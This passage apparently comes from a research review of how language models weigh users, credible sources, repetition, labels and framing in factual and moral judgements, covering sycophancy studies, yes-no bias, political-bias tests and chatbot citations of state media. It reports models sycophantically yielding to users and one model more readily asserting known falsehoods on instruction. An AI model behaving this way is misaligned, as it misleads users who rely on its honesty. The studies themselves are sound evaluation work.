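A model that ignored sources would also be a poor adviser. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of what looks like flattery of the user is an excessive form of the useful practice of revising an answer in response to new information.

Researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice exam questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied who endorsed it. The models followed professors, textbooks and other apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed unqualified third parties, such as a friend of the user, less often than the user. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched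 to the source's option more often than to the user's.

In another test, the prompt stated that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as a sensible reader would.

An invented example shows how much the accuracy should matter. Suppose a question has ten options. The model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right, option D a 5% chance, and the other eight options 5% between them. A source then endorses D. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives these results:

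| Stated accuracy of the source | Chance that D is right | Chance that the model's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 85% |
| 50% | 32% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% |

The model should keep its answer in the first two cases and switch in the third, even though it began 90% confident. If D is wrong, the switch produces an error, but because of misleading evidence rather than bad reasoning. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a revision by the information the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct.

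The assumption about mistakes matters, though. The researchers chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and a source would probably make that mistake more often than others. If half of the source's mistakes are D, a claim from the 90% source leaves D and the model's own answer about equally likely. A model that always follows a 90% source therefore trusts it too much on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

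Models that resist users also tend to resist more trustworthy sources. In a test where half the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. For sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Sonnet 5 seems too easily led by users, while Opus 5 hardly distinguishes a textbook from an unsupported opinion. Accuracy alone would not reveal either problem in this test, because a model would get half the answers right whether it followed every suggestion or none.

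To check whether models were seeking approval, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same influence in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would read the answer. This is good evidence that they weren't adjusting their answers to the audience in the moment, but weaker evidence about where the deference came from. Training that rewards pleasing users could create a habit that persists even when no user will see the answer.

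A result in the paper's appendix also fits the updating explanation poorly. Two older, smaller models received prompts in which the user only wished for a particular option ("I'd be pleased if you said ..."). A wish is not evidence that the option is correct. Llama 3.1 8B still gave way on 57.7% of questions, almost the same as the 57.4% when the user stated a belief or expressed doubt. Qwen2.5 7B gave way more often to wishes (73.6%) than to beliefs and doubts (51.3%). Perhaps these models respond to any option that the prompt singles out, whether or not it gives a good reason to choose that option. That would explain why they follow credible sources, but it would be a cruder process than weighing evidence.

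The reasons for following credible sources don't justify giving a claim more or less weight because of repetition or its source's nationality. Repeating a social media user's table or the engineer's report about the laundry machines should not change the probabilities. Beijing's position doesn't affect whether an argument about Taiwan is sound.

Repetition suggests that a claim is true when the copies have separate origins, and nationality helps predict what someone believes, but not whether the belief is correct. Models may have learned both generalisations from a world in which such patterns are common, but they seem to have relied on them even where the prompt contained enough information to show that neither applied.

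### From facts to moral claims

Shapira and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that we can't expect moral opinions to work the same way as facts. They looked for weights, the numerical parameters inside a model, that supported deference to users on factual questions, then set 1,000 of these to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B, which each have billions of weights.

| How often the model gave way to the user | Before | After |
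|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, factual questions | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moral judgements | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, moral judgements | 54% | 52% |

On factual questions, the change made both models less likely to give way to users, but also less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. Performance on general tests changed little, so the researchers hadn't simply damaged the models. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the weights they found were the same as in the first search. The overlap with weights that supported plain factual recall was about 1%.

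The moral figures come from posts on the same Reddit forum as in the earlier studies. They measure how often user pressure made a model blame a narrator it had first cleared, and they hardly changed. Moral deference may therefore depend on different parts of the model from factual deference, at least in Qwen, where a fall as large as the factual one would have been easy to see. The evidence for Llama is less clear because the percentages seem to come from only about 100 posts. Its five-point fall could be chance, or the true effect could be somewhat larger.

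Kim and Flanigan attached expert and majority opinions to moral questions, but their answer labels are doubtful and they didn't repeat any opinion. Bouleimen and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues (2025) in which models shifted their moral or political positions after discussions with other models or exposure to opposing views. A discussion usually contains arguments as well as speakers' names, so a shift after one doesn't show whether the model was responding to the speaker or to the argument.

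A more direct test could keep the design of the birth date experiment but replace the dates with opinions about Marta. A housing mediator says that she should have told the neighbours, and a tenant posts that she did not need to. In one version the tenant's post appears twice, and in another a second tenant independently agrees. The repeated post should not change the model's judgement, however much weight the second tenant's opinion deserves.

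## People and models judging the same items

It is often unclear how much a moral verdict should change when the case changes, so researchers compare models with people. The cheapest way is to reuse published human results. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, for example, compares models' choices about driverless cars with human preferences from earlier research.

A published average is a weak benchmark because some cases shift people's judgements much more than others. Suppose the threat version of Marta's case makes both people and a model 20 points more lenient, while the average framing effect in the human literature is 5 points. The model has matched people on this case, but compared with the average it would look four times as suggestible. Giving people and the model the same items avoids this error. It also lets researchers check whether the cases that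 shift people's judgements most also shift the model's most, which they can't do with an average alone.

The task can differ for people and models even when the items are the same. People usually judge a series of cases and remember the earlier ones, while a model typically starts afresh each time. People's answers also vary more than one model's answers do across repeated runs. Oh and Demberg found that renaming the options can change a model's answer, so a difference between a model and people may come from the option names rather than the dilemma.

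The human results may also be in the model's training text, especially for famous dilemmas. *A moral Turing test* collected answers from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models to some of these dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. People accept the sacrifice more readily when they don't have to push the victim themselves, and the models reproduced this pattern, perhaps because they had learned it in training.

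### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to make decisions for people or advise people on them. In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these nine. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work.

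In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for moral rules doesn't explain the bias.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. Marta might ask "Should I change the lock?" or "Should I leave the lock as it is?" Someone who answers "no" to both has told her to do two incompatible things. The models leaned towards "no", so their advice could depend on which question she asked. People's answers varied a little with the wording but didn't lean towards "no". A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases in the models and neither in people.

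The omission bias is easier to defend than the lean towards "no". An adviser who knows only one side of a story has some reason to recommend waiting, especially if the action can't be undone. The people in the study weren't in that position. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by its results in the real world, and a preference for inaction might sometimes lead to good results. It is hard to see how a preference for the word "no" could, since it would lead a model to recommend changing the lock or leaving it, depending on how the question was worded.

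Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The chat version, which its developers had trained further to behave as an assistant, had both biases. The base version, without that training, had neither. Centaur, which was trained further on human responses to psychology experiments, also had neither. Further training in general therefore doesn't seem to produce the biases, and chat training is the likely cause.

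This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but it covers one model family and doesn't identify which part of chat training is responsible for the bias. The base version's lack of bias is also ambiguous, because a model that answered every dilemma at random would favour neither inaction nor "no". Centaur's result is more informative if its answers were firm, because it learned from people, who don't lean towards "no" either.

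Newer models don't all share the lean. It is measured as the share of answers that endorse a course of action when endorsing it means answering "yes", minus the share that endorse it when that means answering "no". A consistent respondent scores zero. A model that endorses the action 20% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 80% of the time when it takes a "no" scores −60 points, which is a lean towards "no".

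Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured yes-no bias in ten newer models on 20 established dilemmas. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −91 points, which is close to answering "no" to everything. About 70 of those points came from leaning towards the word "no" and 21 from leaning towards whichever option came second. Reasoning moved the score 70 points closer to zero.

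GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −8, which could be chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a 42-point bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. In an ordinary yes/no question, a bias against the word "yes" could offset this, so a score near zero may reflect two opposing biases.

Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a lean towards "no" in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Replacing neutral options with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Acquiescence bias in people is the opposite tendency, to agree with whatever a survey asks. Huang collected no new human answers, so nobody yet knows how people would respond to the full set of rewordings used to test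 GPT-5.6-Luna.

### Consequences, suffering and family ties

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reduces the effect of answer format by averaging over three ways of asking and both orders of the options. Each of its 302 dilemmas offers one action that breaks a moral rule and one that keeps it. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save the gang's hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, all meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, and the researchers reviewed them.

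The study tested 22 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of any dilemma. The table shows how much each variation raised the share of answers in favour of breaking the rule. The model figures are averages over the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations.

| Variation | In the hostage case | People, in points | 22 models, in points |
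|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | +8.3 | about +10 |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | +10.5 | about +6 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | +12.2 | about +5 |

All 22 models moved in the human direction on average under every variation, although some individual shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 points. The study didn't test irrelevant additions, so part of the movement might be a response to extra text of any kind. This is less likely for the relationship version, which often changes only a word or two.

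These shifts aren't necessarily errors, because the relationship version changes the facts, and many people believe they owe more to family than to strangers. The consequences version also states benefits that the plain version leaves implicit.

People responded most to family ties, while models responded most to consequences. This may be partly because the survey told people to follow their gut feeling, and weighing consequences tends to take deliberation. Deliberation may not fully explain the difference, though, because reasoning did not consistently make models respond more to consequences. In the two models tested with and without reasoning, it raised GPT-5.1's shift only slightly, from 5.3 to 6.2 points, and lowered Qwen3 8B's from 17.5 to 11.6. The human sample also limits the comparison, since 86% of participants were European and about seven in ten were under 35.

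### Does agreement on plain cases predict agreement on shifts?

The researchers classified each plain dilemma by whether most answers favoured breaking the rule, most favoured keeping it, or the split was close to even. They then counted how often a model's answers put a dilemma in the same class as people's answers did. They also calculated a rank correlation between the model's shifts and people's. This correlation is 1 if ranking the variations by how much they shifted answers gives the same order for the model as for people, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

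| Model | Plain cases in the same class as people | Correlation, consequences | Correlation, emotion | Correlation, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 20 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 7 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

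OpenHermes, a small and old model, disagreed with people on most plain cases, but its judgements shifted more like theirs than those of any other model in the study. GPT-4.1 had average or better agreement with people on the plain cases, but its judgements shifted in ways that bore little resemblance to theirs. The researchers conclude that how well a model agrees with people on plain cases is largely unrelated to how closely its shifts match theirs.

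That seems too strong. Across all 22 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.6 between agreement on plain cases and the average of the three shift correlations. Models from the same family are similar, so this is weaker evidence than 22 independent models would provide. Agreement on plain cases still seems to predict human-like shifts to some extent, but the exceptions are large enough to mislead anyone choosing a particular model.

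The human sample is also too small to show how closely any model follows people. With four versions of each dilemma, only about 33 people judged each version. Sampling error alone would make the measured human shift on a single dilemma vary by roughly 11 points. That is about as much as the shifts under the consequences variation differed between dilemmas, and it could account for around half of the differences under the other two variations. Even a model that exactly matched the whole population's responses could therefore get a low correlation. A survey with several hundred people per version would show whether GPT-5.1 does not respond to what changes people's judgements or only appears not to because the comparison relies on 20 noisy measurements.

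### Comments with a label on them

In *Label Over Logic?* (May 2026), the only information Nahar, Tripto and colleagues added was a label. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logical accuracy of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The study measures judgements of reasoning quality rather than of right and wrong, but it is still useful here. The label has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, so there is little doubt about which shifts in the ratings are mistakes.

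Each participant saw one label on every comment, or none. In truth, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

A label that put a human first raised people's ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point but didn't noticeably change their ratings of sound ones, which averaged 3.84. This interaction between label and fallacy was very large for people (partial eta squared = 0.44), but the same statistic was below 0.01 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together. Labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, though no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

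People who saw no label were as strict as those told that AI wrote the comment, even though readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled online comment. People may now suspect AI by default, or "written by a human" may work as a mark of approval. Participants who saw the two human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked the arguments less carefully.

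Although the models' ratings were stable, people were better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when there was no label. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for Gemini and 0.7 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude. With a reassuring label, people's gap shrank to about 0.5 points, smaller than any model's.

Memory may have added to the difference, because participants read the same label 32 times and could come to trust the author, while the models rated each comment separately. The result does not mean that models ignore sources in general. Nahar and colleagues cite other research in which labels affected models' ratings of trust, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* shows that a few words about who someone is can change a moral choice. These models may have learned to disregard "human" and "AI" labels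 when checking logic.

### The same average, different changes

GPT-3 greatly exaggerated people's reaction to articles that blamed immigrants, but models don't always exaggerate human responses. Like people, the models tested by Cheung and colleagues favoured inaction, but more strongly, and they also had a bias towards answering "no" that people did not have. In the context study, models and people shifted in the same direction by similar amounts. Source labels changed people's judgements a lot and models' judgements hardly at all. A single correction factor for predicting people's responses from model results would therefore fail in at least two of the last three comparisons.

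An effect can have the same direction and average size in a model as in people, even when the model is responding to different things. The two invented cases below show the percentage who call the act acceptable when it helps a stranger and when it helps a sister.

| Act | People, stranger | People, sister | Model, stranger | Model, sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise to help someone move house | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
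| Lying to get someone a doctor's appointment | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The model matches people exactly on both plain cases, and its average shift is the same 10 points. Yet it changes its verdict on the lie, where people think the sister makes no difference, and ignores her where people think she matters. In symbols, if $p(x)$ is the share who accept the act in case $x$ and $v(x)$ is the changed case, agreement on verdicts compares the values of $p(x)$. Agreement on shifts compares

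$$\Delta(x) = p(v(x)) - p(x)$$

and the first doesn't determine the second. A plain case records which verdict someone reached but not which features of the case led to it. This is how GPT-4o-mini could match people's ratings of familiar wrongs and then condemn closing a lift door on a mosquito.

Another explanation is that the percentages mean different things for people and models. If 50% of people accept an act, some accept it firmly, some reject it firmly, and a few are close to changing their minds. An added reason persuades those few, so the percentage rises gradually. A model that has settled on an answer gives it in nearly every run, and a new reason then either has no effect or reverses the answer in all the runs. In the human survey, between 30% and 70% of people accepted the act in 60% of the plain dilemmas. For the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, acceptance was in that range for at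 most 20% of the dilemmas.

One of the survey's dilemmas asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people became moderately more likely to choose the ban, while some models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. Another dilemma involves a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three variations made people much more willing to disobey but barely changed the models' answers. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions also taught them to treat an order inside a story as binding. If so, a model could agree with people about hundreds of ordinary cases and still disagree with them whenever someone in the story gives an order.

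## Released products: loaded questions and unreliable sources

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose everything the model read. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model reads their message along with the company's system prompt and sometimes pages from a web search. Tests of released chatbots can show the combined effect of these inputs, but the best-known ones concern politics and news, and measure bias or citations rather than changes in moral verdicts.

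### Charged questions about politics

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. In the set about the US border with Mexico, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question, which is close to out-group threat framing, begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control" and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer.

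GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It also reports that two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

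The size of that improvement is hard to judge because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so zero isn't a realistic target. If those answers scored 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the avoidable bias. If they scored 0.01, it would remove about a third.

The questions on each topic also aren't matched pairs. The "invaded" question asks for a reason not to use the military, while the neutral one asks for an overview, so a good answer to one would be a poor answer to the other. Similarly, charged liberal questions could have a stronger effect because the models lean liberal, or because OpenAI's writers happened to make those questions more provocative.

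OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a thousand is about politics, up to 10% of political replies could show signs of bias.

OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader, and it had a commercial interest in the result. An executive order from July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of the US government (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). There is some outside evidence, but it concerns people's impressions. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how models discussed contentious topics. Because both parties perceived it, the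 perception is less likely to have been only a partisan grievance.

### Opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and its tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what the model would support. A pair counts as even-handed if both replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own.

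| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The comparison with GPT-5 may favour Claude, because Claude's system prompt included instructions to behave in the even-handed way the test rewards, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

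Models from two of Anthropic's competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, so the grader didn't simply favor its own company's model. GPT-5 regraded some of the pairs and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because the six scores in the table average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

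The graders also applied the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A chatbot can also be even-handed without having a stable view. One that writes an equally enthusiastic essay for each side is even-handed, which seems right if users asked for essays. But a chatbot that told both a supporter and an opponent of the same policy that they were right could also pass a test of even-handedness, although this is much like moral sycophancy. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, which should reveal some of this behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

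Newer Claude models do better on both measures. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of replies on the Claude website, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was also more even-handed, mainly when asked to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 more often gave one side a fuller treatment or attached disclaimers to only one of the two essays.

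Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23. Mythos 5.1 has little room left to improve on this test, but the test covers mostly American politics. It also covers only the first reply in a conversation, so a chatbot could pass every pair and still give way when the user objects.

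The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged that the harm would be low. This weakness matters for products that other companies build on the model, where users may have no way of knowing that the prompt contains such an instruction.

OpenAI's progress is harder to follow because its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the default models in ChatGPT, reports results on safety, robustness, health and factual errors but no political bias score.

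### What the companies want chatbots to do

OpenAI bases its test on the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Under the principle "Seeking the Truth Together", ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI says that a model may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and the facts it relies on should stay neutral however slanted the question is. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that users can change how ChatGPT presents the facts but not the facts themselves.

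Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic's post on political bias gives more specific rules. Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. It should also present several perspectives when there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these rules.

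Both companies want a slanted question to get a balanced answer, but OpenAI emphasises whether the slant made the reply less objective, while Anthropic emphasises whether people on opposite sides get equally good help. A chatbot that amplified every user's slant to the same degree would do badly by OpenAI's standard but could do well by Anthropic's.

There is a good case for this kind of restraint, because a popular chatbot talks to so many people that even a slight push towards one side of a moral controversy could have a large total effect. The main objection is that balance can mislead when one side has much the better argument. Anthropic's condition about consensus partly answers this by exempting morally settled questions. But somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and a loaded prompt may affect that decision too. The user who writes that the country "is being invaded" presents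 a disputed description as if everyone accepted it.

It's also unclear how these rules apply to ordinary quarrels. Whether Marta was wrong to change the lock isn't a political question, and a user who asks it probably wants an answer. The threat version of her case sounds more like a dispute about immigration, so a chatbot might be more reluctant to give a verdict on it.

Framing can affect a chatbot's answer even when the chatbot gives no verdict. It might begin with the neighbours' right to a warning when given the plain version, and with the residents' safety when given the threat version. Researchers who counted only verdicts would miss this difference.

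### Citations of state-aligned media

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American national security think tank, examined which sources chatbots cite. FDD put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025, using the same chat interfaces as the public. The questions concerned the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. About a third were neutral, and the rest favoured one side. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources."

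FDD reports that 57% of responses cited at least one state-aligned outlet, meaning one that promotes a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence. FDD's regional experts decided which of the cited outlets met this definition.

This figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which FDD says the chatbots cited 52% of the time. If both percentages have the same base, only 5% of responses cited a state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned because Qatar's government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts the press. It doesn't count the BBC, which it considers editorially independent despite its state funding. A reader who considers Al Jazeera fairly independent on Ukraine or Taiwan would get a much lower figure.

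It is also unclear what the percentages are a share of. Three chatbots answering 180 questions would produce about 540 responses, and 52% of these is about 280, yet FDD counted only 228 citations of Al Jazeera. The 52% may be the share of questions on which at least one chatbot cited it. If FDD calculated the 57% in the same way, the share of individual responses would be lower than 57%.

The wording of the questions seems to have made little difference to which sources the chatbots cited. They cited Al Jazeera for 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of those slanted towards Israel. They cited China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, for 20% of all questions about Taiwan and the same share of those slanted towards Taiwan.

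A chatbot can cite an outlet without accepting what it says. FDD notes that the chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. In one example, ChatGPT answered that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article with a headline about no-go zones covering 70%. FDD presents this as a factual discrepancy, but the two figures describe different things, and 70% is consistent with "more than 50%" anyway. State media can also be a good source for some questions, such as how Beijing responded to an arms sale.

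FDD wants AI companies to label state-aligned outlets and give them less prominence, and it wants the US government to demand evidence from vendors about how their systems choose citations. It therefore has a policy interest in finding a serious problem, while the companies have the opposite interest. FDD's results can't show how often ordinary users see such citations, because few people ask only about these three conflicts and request sources every time.

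### Why the causes are hard to separate

FDD's main explanation for the citations is that chatbots can open some news sites and not others, which has little to do with whether they treat state media as credible. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. Al Jazeera is free to read and doesn't block the main search bots. A chatbot might cite Al Jazeera often because it can't open many of the alternatives.

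The chatbots did seem poor at recognising state media. When FDD asked Claude to identify the state-aligned outlets in a list of all the sources, it missed Iran's state-owned Press TV and added a Cuban news agency that wasn't on the list. But sorting a long list is a different task from judging one article, and Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated views about sources can contradict the preferences they show when choosing between claims.

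The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian government news while appearing independent, is a more direct example of the problem of repetition. FDD found that the models cited Pravda or the Russian state agency TASS for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, although a Google search for the same question returned no Pravda page in the first 100 results.

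If a network like this publishes a false story on forty sites and a chatbot repeats it, someone who sees only the chatbot's answer can't tell whether repetition played a part, or how. The model may have learned the story from many copies in its training text, or the number of copies may have made the search tool more likely to find one. If the search returned several copies, the model may have given the claim more weight because it was repeated, as models did in the laboratory when a repeated claim outweighed a more credible source. Or it may have treated the forty sites as independent sources. Repetition may also have played no part, because no reliable outlet had covered the story and a single copy would have been enough.

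Framing is just as hard to isolate when a chatbot can search the web. If asked how Hamas has disrupted aid deliveries, the chatbot may use different search terms and find different articles than if asked a neutral question about the Rafah crossing. If it then judges one side more harshly, it may be responding to the wording or to new facts in those articles. OpenAI avoided this problem by leaving web search out of its test, so its results don't cover a feature that many people use.

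Products and current events also change during a study. In the six weeks of FDD's data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, Claude began to cite "general knowledge" for some answers, and a ceasefire began in Gaza. Any of these could have changed the citations.

Released products still need to be tested, because laboratory results may not carry over to them. FDD repeated its questions through the API and got quite different sources. For neutral questions about Gaza, citations of the Turkish state agency Anadolu fell from 14 to 2, and the share of questions with an Al Jazeera citation fell from 70% to 45%. Klem and Peters found similarly large differences between websites and APIs when they measured moral sycophancy.

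A researcher could combine the two approaches by saving the pages that a chatbot retrieved and giving them to the same model under controlled conditions. One version would include every copy of a story, another would include only one, and a third would keep all the copies but attribute them to a more reliable outlet. Comparing the model's responses would separate the effects of repetition and credibility after the pages have been retrieved, but not their effects on the search. The experiment would require access to the exact model and system prompt behind the product, which outside researchers often don't have.

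## Attempts to make the judgements steadier

A successful remedy can also help explain the problem. If a model stops favouring a repeated claim when it is instructed to ignore repetition, it could presumably already detect the repetition. If only retraining helps, the cause is more likely a tendency learned in training that instructions can't override. Researchers have tried instructions, retraining and direct changes to a model's activations, but few of their tests measure only moral verdicts.

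### Asking for reasons or for independence

Kim and Flanigan tested their expert and majority notes under three system prompts. The ordinary one asked only for an answer. The second asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first, "ignoring any irrelevant social noise". The third told the model not to conform to outside consensus unless the provided evidence supported it. The table shows how often models followed strong notes that contradicted their first answer to a moral question.

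| System prompt | Followed misleading notes | Followed helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Reasoning first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Independence | 16.3% | 17.2% |

The two columns are almost equal in every row, but this means little because the benchmark's labels matched the models' first answers only about half the time. The differences between the rows are more informative.

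Much of the rise with reasoning comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which followed 11.5% of misleading notes without reasoning and 90.7% with it. Excluding that model, the average rises only from 40.4% to 45.7%. The paper reports an increase in seven of the nine models, but its table shows six. The rate for GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 68.2% to 48.5%. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o, which followed misleading expert notes 10% of the time without reasoning, 32% with brief reasoning and 56% when it could reason at length, although the last figure comes from a subset of the trials.

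To find out why, Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had abandoned a correct answer. In 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the model gave the note's answer anyway. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases, while in 82% the note had become part of the argument. They conclude that reasoning gives social pressure another way to influence the answer. This is plausible, but an argument counts as flawed partly because its conclusion differs from the labelled answer, and the moral labels are doubtful. The sample also contains no cases where a model kept its correct answer, and such arguments might be just as common in those.

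The independence prompt reduced helpful compliance as much as harmful compliance, which the researchers treat as a drawback. But they used every note twice, once to support the right answer and once to support the wrong one, and no note gave a reason. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would have ignored them all. The result suggests that these models can disregard an unsupported opinion when a prompt asks them to, and that their usual deference isn't simply an inability to ignore one. It can't show whether they would still accept the view of an expert who gave a good reason, as the prompt allowed.

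### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues instructed models to disregard repetition and assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer. This helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to the source ranking it had shown without repetition. The instruction worked nearly as well without the sentence about repetition, so most of the benefit seems to have come from drawing attention to the sources.

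The researchers then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, as follows:

1. They made two copies of the model. The teacher stayed fixed, while the student received about 16 million extra parameters that training could adjust.
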